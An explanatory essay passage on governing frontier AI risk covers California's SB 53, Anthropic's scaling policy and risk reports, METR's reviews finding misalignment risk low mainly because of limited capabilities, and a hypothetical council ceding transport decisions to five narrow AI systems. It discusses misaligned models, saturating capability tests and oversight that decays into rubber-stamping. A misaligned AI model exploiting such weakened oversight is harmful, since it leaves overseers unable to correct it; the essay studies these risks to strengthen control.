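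By late 2026, companies and lawmakers had mostly chosen capability thresholds and written assessments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. It requires large developers to publish how they assess that risk but sets no maximum probability. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define measurable levels of risk, based mainly on what a model can do.

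Anthropic's policy relies on what thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes as a "strong argument" that risk is acceptable. It also calls for a risk report every three to six months. The reports resemble safety cases, but they express likelihood in words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which readers can interpret very differently. One reader might take "unlikely" to mean a 5 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned and think the safeguards would fail one time in five, while another might assume 1 percent and one time in 20.

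0.05 × 0.2 = 1 percent

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05 percent

Two people could both agree with the report even if their estimates differed by a factor of 20. Rough numerical ranges would at least reveal the disagreement, even if nobody could prove who was right.

The commitment to stop has also become weaker. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published in thezvi, includes a critic's complaint that Anthropic's new policy abandoned its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A threshold provides little protection if the company can revise it on reaching it, so legislators would have to make it binding.

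### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has checked some of Anthropic's claims. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the models' training or Anthropic's safeguards, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

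The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions.

The argument from limited capabilities holds only while those capabilities stay limited, and the models are improving. Similarly, a car that can't go faster than walking pace is unlikely to kill anyone, even if it steers badly. That is a good reason to allow it on the street, but only until the maker fits a bigger engine. Anthropic's own grade for misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low" between its two reports, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary.

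The tests that would show when the argument no longer holds are also becoming less useful. According to the same commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate AI research have saturated, meaning the models do too well for the tests to measure how good they are. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR much more access, again found that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A regulator who relied on a capability threshold would need harder tests before the models reached it.

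### Many narrow systems together

Suppose the city council that refused to let an AI run its transport policy buys five smaller systems to time the traffic lights, set bus fares, plan bus routes, price parking and forecast the transport budget. Each system has a defined task and meets its reliability target, and officials approve every recommendation.

The traffic system slows the cars in one district to prevent crashes, which also delays the buses. Passengers leave, so the fare system raises fares to cover costs, and more passengers leave. The route system then cancels a bus that runs nearly empty. Elderly residents can no longer get to the hospital, although nobody at the council decided this and no system made a mistake by its own standard.

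If the officials approve whatever the systems recommend, the council has handed over most of its transport policy without voting to do so. Setting a separate reliability target for each of the five tasks does not limit this, because the harm comes from how the systems interact. Several of the systems may also use the same general-purpose model, so one fault in it could affect them all, just as the failure of a shared power supply can disable three flight computers.

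Drexler's answer is to keep planning separate from deciding. Several competing systems would propose plans, others would criticise them, and people would choose. He argued that using different, competing systems would also make collusion hard. This could work well for a few large decisions a year, but officials who approve hundreds of fares and timetables a week would probably stop reading them, as drivers stop watching the road. AI companies may face the same problem in their own research. According to the critic's list that thezvi quotes, Claude now "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development tasks, which Amodei regards as ordinary business.

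The council can still keep its authority if officials set each system's aims, have time to reject its advice and know how to do the work without it. To test these conditions, the council could turn off one system for a week each year to see whether the staff can cope, and assign someone to track what happens to residents across all five systems. It could also occasionally add an obviously bad recommendation to the real ones, such as cancelling the only bus to the hospital, and see whether anyone rejects it.
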